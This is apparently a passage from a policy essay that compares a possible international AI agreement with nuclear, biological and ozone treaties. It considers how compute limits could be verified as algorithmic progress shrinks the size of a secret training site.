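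The disagreement was largely about who had to give up an advantage first. The United States would face the same question in an AI agreement, because it is ahead. Scher and colleagues give both powers a veto, which avoids the Baruch Plan's other problem and makes their agreement easier to sign but harder to enforce.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

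In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and many experts give the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty part of the credit. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq worked on a bomb in secret while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they learned how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then gained stronger powers to look for undeclared activity. An AI agreement that inspected only declared data centres would likewise miss secret ones.

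The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

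Biological weapons are hard to inspect because a weapons laboratory can be small and look much like a vaccine laboratory. The Soviet case shows that a whistleblower can expose what satellites miss, but that took well over a decade, and a secret AI project might need only a few years.

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Countries report how much they produce and trade, members restrict trade with outsiders, and richer countries help poorer ones pay for alternatives. Every country eventually joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals.

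The protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell. Scientists could detect this violation without visiting factories because the gas mixes into the atmosphere. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace, apart from heat and electricity use. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, but there is no substitute for a more capable AI.

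### Whether AI is more like nuclear power or biology

| Feature of AI | Resembles | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies make the essential chips | Ozone-destroying chemicals, which also had few producers | Makes supply easier to control |
| Frontier training needs large sites with heavy power use | Nuclear facilities | Makes large violations easier to find |
| Most countries depend on others for chips and models | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which offer members technology or trade | Gives countries a reason to join |
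| The leader has to give up part of its advantage | The Baruch Plan | Makes an agreement harder to reach |
| The same chips and skills serve permitted and forbidden work | Biological research | Makes violations easier to disguise |
| Better software reduces the number of chips needed | Biological research, which needs only small sites | Makes violations easier to hide over time |

Today frontier training looks more like the nuclear case, but better software is making it more like the biological one. If training a dangerous model now required a site with 100,000 H100s, foreign agencies could easily find the site. At the pace of software progress Chan and colleagues estimate, a site with about 2,500 would be enough in two years, and one with about 60 in four. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could reliably find a site with 1,000. If the computation needed fell more slowly, to a third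 each year, the site would still need about 1,200 chips after four years. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if governments reached it soon, unless they also slowed research on algorithms.

Chips spread across many small sites work less efficiently than one large cluster, so these figures somewhat overstate how quickly a secret project could shrink. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* likewise argues that even hundreds of small consumer chips do not easily replace one AI chip, because they have too little memory and communicate too slowly.

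Governments do not have to solve every part of verification before they begin. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment, and the limit formally took effect in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the experiment as a precedent for cooperation between rivals on AI. American and Chinese engineers could test ways of monitoring a data centre before their governments agree on any limit. But if they take 16 years, as the nuclear negotiators did, the sites they need to monitor may by then be too small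 to find.
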